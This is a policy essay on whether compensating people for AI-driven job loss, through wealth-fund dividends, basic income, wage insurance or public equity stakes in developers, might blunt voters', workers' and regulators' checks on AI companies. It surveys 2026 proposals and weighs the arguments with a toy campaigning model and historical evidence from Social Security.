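# Could generous compensation for job loss weaken democratic checks on AI developers?

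## The payments on offer and the checks on AI developers

Displacement compensation is money or assets that people receive because AI or other automation has taken or may take their work. Some schemes pay only workers who lose a job, while others pay every citizen, on the reasoning that nobody can predict whose work AI will affect. For decades, governments have compensated workers hurt by foreign trade. In 2026, American politicians of both parties and the heads of several frontier developers began proposing to share out the wealth of the AI industry itself. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

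Such payments might make a hard transition bearable, but they might also change who has power over it. Part of the pressure for rules on AI comes from people who fear for their jobs, and a public that receives regular cheques from the industry may press less hard. A government that depends on AI revenue may also regulate AI companies less. Commentators often treat these two effects as one, but either could happen without the other. Voters might stay furious while their government comes to depend on AI revenue, or they might lose interest while regulators carry on as before.

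In the summer of 2026, a proposal to share AI developers' equity with the public coincided with government checks on those developers. At the beginning of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that every leading American developer put the same share of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Six days before the news broke, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic had spent most of June with two of its Claude models switched off worldwide under American export controls.

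The company was therefore offering shares to the same government that was deciding when OpenAI could release its products. Axios (2026) observed in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. The timing is weaker evidence of a bargain than it first appears, because Altman had pitched a government stake as early as the start of 2025, long before the dispute over GPT-5.6. He presents it as a way to give the public a share of AI's gains. The terms were also loose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (2026) gave a range of 1% to 5%, which OpenAI would donate, not sell.

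If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's $42.6 billion would yield about $2.1 billion, or some $6 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That would do little by itself to make people content. Other schemes now under discussion are more than a hundred times as large and work quite differently.

### Forms of compensation

| Form | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment |
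|---|---|---|---|
| Help for displaced workers: wage insurance, retraining, longer unemployment benefit | Taxpayers in general, or AI companies through a special tax | People who lose a job or have to take a worse one | The person's own job loss; some benefits start only when unemployment is high |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers, through taxes on capital, consumption or AI | Everyone | Nothing, though some plans wait for mass displacement |
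| Dividend from a public wealth fund | The companies in which the fund holds shares | Every citizen | The fund's yearly payout |
| Public shareholding | Existing shareholders, whose portion of the company shrinks | The state, or citizens through personal accounts | A gift, a purchase or a tax payable in shares |
| Subsidised jobs | Taxpayers | Employers, and through them the workers they hire | A hire |

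Wage insurance, probably the least familiar of these payments, tops up the wages of someone who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If a clerk on $60,000 ends up in a job that pays $40,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $10,000 a year, for a limited time and up to a cap. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends wage insurance and cites American evidence that the government recovers the cost, because people return to work, draw less unemployment benefit and pay more income tax. It acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also reports mixed results for traditional government retraining courses and significant income gains from short programmes with ties to particular employers.

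A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns the state spends on citizens or pays out to them. A dividend is a regular payment to every citizen from such a fund or from other shared revenue. A government can own shares in a company without paying citizens a dividend. For example, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the deal included no payment to citizens.

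Economists also distinguish basic income, which is cash, from basic capital, which is an income-earning asset given to everyone. The difference grows with automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, modelled an economy in which AI can perform every essential task. The scarce input is then the computing hardware and robots that AI runs on, and the share of national income going to their owners rises towards 100%. In that economy, only two sorts of policy keep inequality down: a capital stake for everyone, or a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by capital taxes. A fixed payment, or one funded by taxes on wages, would fall steadily behind capital income. This is a theoretical result about full automation, not a forecast, but it explains why several recent proposals would give people shares.

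The condition that triggers payments matters as much as the asset behind them, because job losses and concentrated gains need not arrive together. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios that combine faster growth, displacement, inequality and a higher capital share in different ways. A scheme that starts only when unemployment is high pays nothing in a year when people keep their jobs but the owners of capital take most of the growth. A fund dividend pays in that year, but it may shrink in a stock-market slump, when many people are out of work.

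Compensation would also need funding. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), by Asad Ramzanali, director of AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, lists possible taxes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, do not make a profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, and a higher rate would raise nothing from them for now. Many proposals therefore target shares, revenue, electricity or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), which can be taxed before a company makes a profit. Ramzanali adds that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so mass displacement would reduce the government's income just as demand for compensation grew.

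### The proposals as they stand in December 2026

OpenAI first described its public wealth fund in April, in the policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and would pay the returns directly to citizens whatever their existing wealth. The payments would not depend on unemployment reaching a threshold. OpenAI left the financing to later talks between policymakers and AI companies, and The Decoder pointed out this gap when the paper appeared. OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". The 5% donation would fill part of the financing gap if the other developers matched it, but none had agreed to do so by July.

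President Trump has embraced public ownership without publishing a plan. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would in effect become a partner of the companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the likely candidates. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts. PYMNTS could not establish whether the earnings would go to the general Treasury, where Congress would have to vote on spending them, or to a separate fund (*Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund) in an executive order of February 2025. But a president cannot create one by order, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute has pointed out (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically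 important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has gone further than either and has written a bill. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he released on 18 June, would work as follows, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary:

- Any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would owe the Treasury 50% of its equity, within 90 days.
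- Companies that also run other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public owned half of the AI business only.
- The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, for direct payments and for other measures to raise living standards.
- Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

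The commissioners would also vote the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a commission that would block corporate decisions that harm Americans. So the bill would create both a payment and a new check on developers, while neither Trump's remarks nor OpenAI's paper proposes both.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and promises a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American, so the cheques alone would use up money that is also supposed to support health care, education and housing. The valuation also holds only if share prices do not fall when half of every company is transferred. The "one-time" tax would recur, because a company issuing new shares, even to pay its staff, would have to cede half of them too,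 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Altman told Sanders in June that he could not support the 50% threshold but wanted to work with him on the general idea, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*.

Anthropic's support for a tax-funded dividend is more conditional than people often suggest. The company ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it favours wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain staff, and investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and add monthly payments for people who have exhausted it. It would consider "digital dividends" from taxes on the digital sector, basic income, sovereign wealth funds and levies on AI use only if unemployment passed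 its historical peaks, and it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been a little more definite. In an essay covered by Fortune (2026), he backed mechanisms such as a universal basic income if AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently, and suggested funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic published its economic plan together with a plan for regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces both, supports government authority to block dangerous deployments. At least on paper, then, one developer has offered more compensation and more oversight together.

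In an essay for Time in May, Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger sites paying more. She also wants a wealth tax on AI billionaires, and Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'* quotes her as open to "even bigger and bolder" measures. The money would fund public programmes rather than a general dividend. FinanceBuzz lists universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance among its uses.

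A plan from Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who was running for the House, is closer to insurance for the whole country. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes direct payments that would begin only once AI "meaningfully displaces" American workers. A token tax and public stakes in frontier developers would provide some of the money.

Musk's "universal high income" is the simplest and least complete proposal. He has called federal cheques the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, but has not said who would fund them. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, the political writer Kyle Saunders recalls Sanders asking Musk how he would pay for the scheme when he opposes even a 5% tax on his own fortune.

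Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, two writers on AI policy, reject both basic income and public shareholdings. Their essay *Betting on Humans*, as Saunders summarises it, starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether AI will end work or rearrange it. They would raise the corporate income tax for all companies, not just those in AI, and subsidise firms to hire and train junior workers, whose jobs look most exposed. Firms would be paid when they hire, so no one would have to prove that AI caused a job loss. Leicht and Ball also want to end tax rules that favour machines over workers, and to make developers share data on how people use their models.

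None of these proposals has become law. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and any deal to take shares from the developers would probably need an act of Congress as well. The clearest progress since July came from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who turned an idea he had floated in the spring into a bill. It would tax AI tokens and, in the event of mass unemployment, spend the revenue on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). On 19 November campaigners were still demanding a tax on the fortunes that AI companies' stock-market listings will create, according to Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'* (2026). If Congress does not pass the Sanders and Casar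 bills before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, they will lapse and have to be introduced again.

Public opinion is not the obstacle to AI-related taxes, according to two surveys that Ramzanali cites. In an October survey, 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey, 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI and spend the money on worker support.

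### Ways to make a developer change course

A democratic check is any way citizens or their representatives can make a developer change its plans. The main checks depend on different people.

- In elections, voters can remove officials who let developers do as they please. Enough of them have to care about AI for it to decide their vote, and at least one candidate has to offer something different.
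- Statutes bind every developer within a legislature's reach. Legislators have to assemble a majority, usually with a president's or governor's signature. One example is the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March to pause new data centres until national safeguards exist, which Fortune (2026) thought unlikely to advance.
- Regulators can demand tests, delay a release or impose a fine. Officials have to be willing to use those powers, and a legislature has to have granted them.
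- Courts can order a company to stop or to pay damages, but only after somebody sues or prosecutes. That may be an injured customer or a public lawyer, such as the 42 state attorneys general who were investigating OpenAI in July.
- Organised workers can refuse to build, supply or use a system. A union or an informal group of employees has to persuade enough members to stop work, and the employer has to need them.
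- Towns, counties and states can deny developers permission to build data centres. Councillors, zoning boards and residents who turn up at hearings do most of this work, and New York's legislature passed a moratorium for the whole state this year. A developer refused in one place can try another.

Compensation may affect some checks more than others. Elections, strikes and local refusals depend on large numbers of ordinary people making an effort, and those people would receive the payments. Statutes and regulation depend on officials, who may care more about AI's contribution to the budget. A court can hear a case from a single determined plaintiff, even if no one else is angry.

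### Acquiescence, leverage and rent

Acquiescence means not acting against something one could oppose. Someone who tells a pollster they dislike a data centre but skips the planning hearing has acquiesced without approving. Polls measure what people think of AI companies, so they are poor evidence of whether a payment has quieted anyone. How people vote, whether they strike and whether they turn up to public meetings are better evidence. Payments could bring about acquiescence without winning approval, by making opposition seem less worth the trouble. They could also increase opposition, if a secure income gives people the time and courage to object.

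Leverage is what a group can credibly withhold or threaten, such as labour, taxes or votes. A dockworkers' strike works because it keeps ships waiting. If machines can unload the ships, the same strike costs the employer nothing, however many people join it. Compensation can replace these workers' wages, but they lose their leverage whether or not they are compensated. Any influence they keep has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the vote, so it matters a great deal whether displaced people could win more money later or only hope to keep what they have.

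Rent, in the economist's sense, is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to produce it. If a barrel of oil costs $30 to find and pump, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $80, the other $50 is rent. Whoever controls the well can give away much of that $50 and still keep pumping, which makes rent an attractive source of dividends. Frontier AI might eventually produce very large rents. Growiec and his co-authors note that the cost of training limits the field to a handful of companies, while a finished model can spread almost at once to whatever hardware is available, so the winners may take most of the market. The leading developers currently lose money, so much of the wealth that the ownership plans would share out reflects investors' expectations of future rent.

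A rentier state gets most of its income from rents and little from taxing its citizens. The usual examples sell oil. DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds on revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the American government has no such claim on AI. It would have to tax the companies, buy their shares or accept shares as a gift, and if the shares were a gift, the companies would have a say in the terms.

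## The case that compensation would weaken the checks

Noreena Hertz (2026), who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, argues in a Project Syndicate op-ed that the ideas of Musk, Altman and other AI executives would share only the returns from AI, leaving the chips, models and platforms that earn them in the same few hands. One of her examples is Altman's older plan for an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and pay every adult a dividend, but would give neither workers nor the public any control over OpenAI. Under such schemes, she writes, people would receive "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power".

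Hertz also doubts that the money would come in time. The executives promise dividends once AI has delivered its productivity gains, but she expects that by then the owners will have turned those gains into concentrated shareholdings and inherited fortunes. Her criticism mostly doesn't apply to the bill Sanders introduced later, because it would give the public voting shares almost immediately.

In *Beyond Redistribution*, Ava Liu, a fellow in law, technology and labour at Harvard Law School, objects that people who propose a universal income as the answer to automation treat job losses as inevitable, although managers decide which tasks to automate. Amazon chose which warehouse jobs to give to machines, and supermarkets installed self-checkouts to shift work onto customers. If everyone takes such decisions as given, workers can argue only about how much they should receive afterwards, and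 not about who decides. Liu adds that firms may automate more aggressively if they know that the state will support the people they lay off, which makes the state "a collaborator" when it should be a check on them.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) only partly supports Liu's point about aggressive automation. In its model, firms save money by replacing workers but also reduce the spending that all firms depend on. Each firm bears only a fraction of that loss, so together they automate too much. A universal income doesn't change each firm's calculation, because people receive the same amount whether or not they have jobs. However, the extra spending may attract more firms, so that each bears a smaller fraction of the loss and over-automation grows. In this model a universal income affects automation only through spending, whereas Liu also has in mind the political cover it gives employers.

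Parliamentary debate has not shifted to compensation either. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. When speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were for investment and faster adoption, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, 20.6% for training and only 2.3% for compensation. This is weak evidence against Liu, since compensation can hardly crowd out other demands where almost nobody has offered it. The large share for adoption fits her complaint that politicians take automation for granted.

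In *AI, universal basic income, and power* (2025), Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon of Simon Fraser University argues that technology leaders back a universal income to win a "social license" for putting AI everywhere and to head off a backlash over jobs. He thinks the offer shapes people's beliefs, and he draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, which is domination that lasts because the people under it accept it as natural. In his view, the leaders come to look like benefactors, and recipients become passive beneficiaries of a system they do not control.

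If Bélisle-Pipon is right, people who receive AI money should come to think better of AI companies, and polls could detect the change. Hertz's version of the argument requires only that people acquiesce. Bélisle-Pipon's main evidence is a study that Altman helped to fund, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month and found no significant improvement in the quality of their jobs, their education or their overall health. This is a reason to doubt that cash solves the problems of displacement, but it does not show that cash makes people more accepting of the industry.

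### Why the companies would offer it

Saunders calls the dividend "elite self-preservation". He relies on Peter Turchin, who studies why societies fall into unrest and looks for three warning signs: falling living standards, more people seeking elite positions than there are positions, and a state short of money and legitimacy. Saunders thinks AI worsens all three, especially the second, because it threatens lawyers, analysts and programmers, who are educated and well connected and know how to organise. He argues that ruling classes in this position "redistribute something, widen the circle, buy time".

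Statements by some of the executives support his argument. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Amodei wrote in January that if billionaires did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". In late May, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption and test ways of sharing the gains.

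This is fairly good evidence that self-preservation is a motive, at least for Amodei, who put it in writing. But he was warning about a tax law written by a mob. He was not offering money in return for lighter regulation, and his company supports government authority to block dangerous deployments. Self-preservation can mean keeping a fortune, avoiding limits on building AI, or both, and the quotation is evidence only of the first.

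Owners could also have a commercial reason to pay. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which AI replaces every skilled worker, the middle class disappears and companies that sell mass-produced luxuries lose their customers. The owners of technology, who hold political power in the model, can restore demand by blocking AI or by taxing their own profits to fund a universal income. An owner who could set policy alone would normally choose the income, and would block AI only if the state could not collect enough tax. When owners lobby against each other, the makers of necessities tend to win. Because people buy necessities anyway, these makers push the payment down to zero if lobbying also sets the tax.

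The workers in Saint-Paul's model have no political power, so the model cannot show whether compensation would reduce their opposition. It does show that owners may treat payment and restriction as alternatives even when nobody is protesting.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but the version that concerns citizens needs four premises:

1. Displaced workers each suffer a large loss, which gives them a reason to organise.
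2. Their pressure also carries demands that few people would organise for alone, such as safety rules for AI.
3. Compensation removes their reason to act.
4. Nobody replaces them.

If all four hold, generous compensation removes the support that would have passed the safety rules, and too few people want those rules for their own sake to pass them on their own.

A clerk who loses a $60,000 job to AI knows exactly what they have lost, while someone who worries about a dangerous model shares a small or uncertain risk with everyone else. The clerk is much more likely to turn up at a meeting. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andy Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but he bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote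 for each extra point of unemployment.

There are already signs that the second premise is true. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters union has argued that autonomous vehicles threaten public safety as well as jobs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In April 2026, Sanders, the car workers' union president Shawn Fain and other labour leaders called for regulatory safeguards and a moratorium on AI data centres (OECD, *US Labor Leaders Warn of AI's Potential Threat to Jobs and Society*, 2026). Hall expects mass job losses to bring much stronger demands, including bans on AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation and direct intervention against the largest AI companies.

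All of these demands, though, would slow the replacement of workers. A drivers' union gains if the public thinks driverless lorries are dangerous, but it has no similar interest in developers testing whether their models could help with biological weapons. The second premise is therefore stronger for broad measures, such as a moratorium, than for the narrow technical rules that many people mean by AI safety.

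The unions have come close to stating the third premise. According to Futurism's *Injury to One*, the union leaders who appeared with Sanders want a pause on AI development until there are ample safety nets for displaced workers. If Congress built those safety nets, it would meet the condition for ending the pause, even if AI were no safer. Some opponents of the unions would welcome safety nets in return for an end to the campaign against AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one critic told the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to stop campaigning against the technology and press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers.

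Saunders himself gives a reason to doubt that money would be enough. He thinks professionals who lose their careers want their role and status back more than they want money, which makes them harder to placate with payments than people who are hungry. On his account, these professionals are also the workers best able to organise.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing, so anger over layoffs spreads well beyond those who lose their jobs. Compensation may calm people who are angry about a friend's hardship, but it may not calm those who fear losing their own jobs.

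### An invented example

In this invented example, a legislature will pass a rule limiting which AI systems developers may release if more than 30 of the country's 100 citizens campaign for it. Campaigning costs each person 4 in time and money. The rule would save the jobs of 20 workers, who would otherwise lose 10 each. It would also reduce a danger, which is worth 5 to each of 15 other citizens. The remaining 65 care too little to campaign. Each of the 35 supporters would gain more than 4, so they all campaign and the rule passes.

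If the government promises to cover 70% of any displaced worker's loss, each worker stands to lose only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning, and so does not campaign. The fifteen others still campaign, but they are too few, and the rule fails even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger. If compensation covers only 50%, each worker stands to lose 5 and still campaigns, so the rule passes.

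| Share of the loss covered | Loss left to each worker | Workers campaigning | Total campaigning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 35 | Rule passes |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 35 | Rule passes |
| 59% | 4.1 | 20 | 35 | Rule passes |
| 61% | 3.9 | 0 | 15 | Rule fails |
| 70% | 3 | 0 | 15 | Rule fails |

Workers stop campaigning once compensation covers more than 1 − *c*/*L* of the loss, where *c* is the cost of campaigning and *L* is the loss. In this example, the threshold is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Raising compensation from nothing to half of the loss would not affect the rule, but raising it from 59% to 61% would defeat it. A modest scheme could therefore leave the checks as they were, and evidence about modest schemes may reveal little about generous ones.

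Workers' losses differ in practice, which can lower the threshold. Suppose ten of the workers stand to lose 10 and the other ten only 6. The second ten drop out once compensation passes a third of their loss, which leaves 25 campaigners, and the rule fails. Only five of the original 35 need to drop out for the rule to fail, so an opponent could defeat it by paying a few workers generously and the rest nothing.

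The kind of payment also matters. In the example, workers receive the money only if they lose their jobs, as with wage insurance. A universal income goes to people with and without jobs, so a worker who would have lost 10 by losing a job still loses 10. It could quiet people only by making that loss easier to bear, and the sums paid or projected so far are small. Basic-income pilots usually pay at most about $1,000 a month, according to The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*. That is a fifth of the clerk's $60,000 salary. Liu cites a projection that Altman's American Equity Fund would pay $13,500 a year after ten years, a little over a fifth.

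A dividend from AI companies' profits could work differently, because a rule that held back the companies would also shrink the dividend. Suppose the rule would cost every citizen 2 in lost dividends, with no other compensation. The workers would be as angry as before, would still gain 8 from the rule, and would campaign for it. The fifteen people who care about safety would gain only 3 and would stay at home. That would leave twenty campaigners, which is not enough.

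The example is incomplete. One person among 35 rarely decides whether a rule passes, so people who care only about their own gain would mostly not campaign even without compensation. Those who do campaign often do so out of anger, loyalty or a sense of duty, and a payment may not affect these motives. A union can also lower the cost of campaigning. If the cost were 2 instead of 4, the workers would keep campaigning until compensation passed 80%.

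### A government that lives on AI revenue

Compensation could weaken the checks even if every citizen stayed as angry as before. If AI companies supplied a large part of public revenue, a rule that delayed a product or broke up a company would cost the Treasury money, and officials would have their own reason to regulate the industry less strictly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, argues that redistribution may leave citizens with less power over the state. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative, which gives them some hold over it. That hold weakens if the revenue comes from AI instead, much as it does in rentier states that live on oil. Redistribution may then make matters worse, because citizens who depend on the state for their income give it economic leverage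 over them. The paper describes this as shifting a burden, since people protect themselves against the economy by relying more heavily on the state just when it has less reason to serve them.

Saunders adds that the American government would regulate the AI companies, buy from them and own part of them at the same time. It has regulated and bought from defence contractors for eighty years, and has managed the conflict of interest, badly in his view, with procurement rules and recusals. He regards ownership as the new and unmanaged part of that conflict.

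A scheme's effect on workers depends mostly on how much it pays, and its effect on the government depends mostly on where the money comes from. Wage insurance funded by a general corporate tax might quiet displaced workers without making the Treasury depend on AI. A tax on AI companies that funded warships would create that dependence without compensating anyone. Dependence is also a more distant danger, since the leading developers do not yet make the profits that would support a government.

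### Money and control

The argument is compatible with compensating displaced people. Liu says a universal income could reduce inequality and help people who lose their wages. Bélisle-Pipon wants progressive taxes on AI wealth and more spending on retraining. Hertz proposes a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies to pay for support in countries without a frontier developer.

Liu, Bélisle-Pipon and Hertz want people to gain some control along with the money. Liu would strengthen unions and employee ownership, Bélisle-Pipon would give the public a part in decisions about AI, and Hertz would not let the companies write the rules and safeguards. Refusing to pay people would not preserve their leverage either. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects full automation to remove it in any case.

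Hertz also qualifies her own warning. "A stipend can pacify; it can also be tinder for revolt," she writes, and she thinks people with enough to live on but no political power are unlikely to stay docile for ever. If so, the third premise may hold for some years and then fail. But she also predicts that the owners will secure their position early, so a public that stayed quiet for ten years could then find the companies much harder to restrain.

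## The case that compensation would leave the checks as strong or stronger

Compensation may give workers less reason to act, as the case against it assumes, but it could also give them the means. Organising takes time and money and can get people fired, so it is hard for someone who is two weeks from missing the rent. Supporters of a basic income have argued for decades that money from outside the labour market makes people harder to push around, and some expect it to make them bolder in politics too.

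### The power to say no

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist defines freedom as "the power to say no". He argues that most people can refuse any one employer but not all of them, because somebody already owns all the land and resources, and those without property must serve an owner to live. He illustrates this with a casino in the Nevada desert. At first, anyone who dislikes the odds can drive past. Twenty years later the casino covers the whole state, and visitors unhappy with one of the small casinos inside it are told to go elsewhere but have nowhere else to go. An unconditional income large enough to live on would let everyone refuse all employers.

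Widerquist, in *Basic Income as Power to the People (Janus Debates Preview Part 2)*, extends the idea to politics. He compares voting to a multiple-choice test in which wealthy donors have narrowed the options, and he calls a livable basic income "the ultimate check in government and in economics" because even the weakest person can use it alone. It would also give workers an "inexhaustible strike fund", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Some employers seem to have feared this. During the Nixon-era debate over a guaranteed income, a spokesperson for the National Association of Manufacturers testified that union members should lose the payment as soon as a labour dispute began, which suggests that the association did not expect the money to quiet workers.

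If Widerquist is right, the safety rule in the invented campaign, which fails unless more than 30 people join, could still pass. When compensation covered 70% of a lost job, each of the 20 workers had 3 left to lose and campaigning cost 4, so they stayed at home. Suppose a secure income also cuts the cost of campaigning to 2, because people no longer risk being unable to pay the rent if they miss a shift or annoy an employer. All 20 workers would then campaign again, since campaigning would cost less than the 3 they stood to lose, and together with the 15 people who care about the danger they would be enough to pass the rule. Other people who value the rule at 3 might also join for the first time, for the same reason.

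However, even at the lower cost of acting, workers do not act once compensation exceeds 80% of their loss. The result depends on whether the money reduces the loss faster than it reduces the cost of acting, which varies by type of payment. Wage insurance reduces the loss directly but does little for someone who still has a job and is afraid to organise. A universal income lowers the cost of acting and leaves most of the loss in place, so it is less likely than wage insurance to discourage people from acting.

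Van Parijs and Vanderborght, who support a basic income, also think that the form of the payment matters. In *Basic income*, they argue that the money should go to every individual, rich or poor, with no duty to look for work. People could then turn down bad jobs, and could take a badly paid job they like without losing the payment. They think a benefit paid only to people with low incomes, with nothing asked in return, would amount to "hush money" for those stuck in unemployment. They are worried about people being shut out of work and do not discuss protest, but the phrase is close to what critics fear from displacement compensation.

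AI may weaken workers' power to say no, because employers may need them less. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2021), in *Exit strategy or exit trap*, argue that a threat to quit will move an employer only if the worker has the legal right to leave, a comparable job to go to, and an income to cover the gap. A basic income supplies only the income. If many people want each job, the employer can easily replace whoever leaves, and if a machine can do the work, the employer may not need to replace them at all. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere add that a basic income could make lay-offs more socially acceptable, which would leave the state subsidising involuntary unemployment. Liu has a similar worry.

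Widerquist's view has some support from a 1970s experiment that offered a guaranteed income to every low-income household in Dauphin, a small Canadian town. David Calnitsky re-examined the results and found that firms in Dauphin raised the wages in their job advertisements, while firms in a comparison group did not. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere accept the finding and attribute it mainly to young parents and school-leavers working less, which made employers in a small town compete for everyone else. Employers with a cheap automated alternative might abolish the jobs instead.

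This objection weakens the case for compensation as a strike fund more than the case for it as support for political campaigning. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' labor, but people can lobby a legislator, speak at a zoning hearing or vote even if no employer needs them. If AI replaces much of the workforce, only the political half of Widerquist's argument could still hold, and it needs evidence that people with a secure income use it for politics.

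### Recipients who organise

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of an existing programme on later politics. Paul Pierson gave the idea its standard form in a 1993 review article, which describes two ways this effect can occur. A programme can give people resources, such as money and time, and it can teach them what to expect from the government and from their own efforts.

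Social Security, the American public pension, is the best-known case. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. By the early 1980s they had overtaken younger people in voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials, according to *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, by Andrea Campbell, a political scientist at MIT. Campbell thinks the pension contributed by giving retired people income and free time, and by tying their welfare visibly to decisions in Washington. She thinks it also turned old age into a shared identity that parties and groups such as AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, could organise around. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a large volume of letters, and the proposals soon failed.

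Richer Americans normally do more of almost every kind of political activity, but in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, Campbell (2002) found that poorer older people were more likely than richer ones to have written to an official about Social Security. Older people in the two poorest fifths got more than 80% of their income from the programme, compared with 18% in the richest fifth. The pattern was weaker for voting and donating, as she had expected, because people vote for many reasons and donating takes spare money. In a 1981 survey, 81% of older people followed news of Social Security closely, compared with 54% of younger people.

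In a 1990 survey that Campbell used, the older respondents had few obvious political advantages. A third had no high-school diploma, compared with 9% of people aged 35 to 49, and their average family income was about $24,000, against almost $46,000. But they had more than 12 free hours a day, against five for the younger group. Displaced workers with a secure income would also have free time, and Campbell's findings seriously challenge the idea that depending on the state makes people docile.

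Social Security recipients feel no shame in defending the programme because they paid into it during their working lives. Compensation might lack this advantage, since payments to people who have lost their jobs can look like charity. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* examines a programme that shamed recipients deliberately. Old-Age Assistance began paying destitute older Americans in 1936, and policymakers made applicants submit to intrusive scrutiny because they feared the programme might become too popular. Some states chose to pay more per person and others to cover more people. In counties with many older residents, an extra $84 a year per recipient, the average rise between presidential elections, raised turnout by 0.93 percentage points, while wider coverage did not raise it.

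Gallup polls from the time fit this result, since recipients reported voting less than other older people in 1936 and had caught up by 1940. The county figures cannot prove that the extra voters were recipients, because the recipients' adult children may have benefited too. Even so, turnout rose where payments were more generous, whereas in the invented campaign generous payments lead people to drop out.

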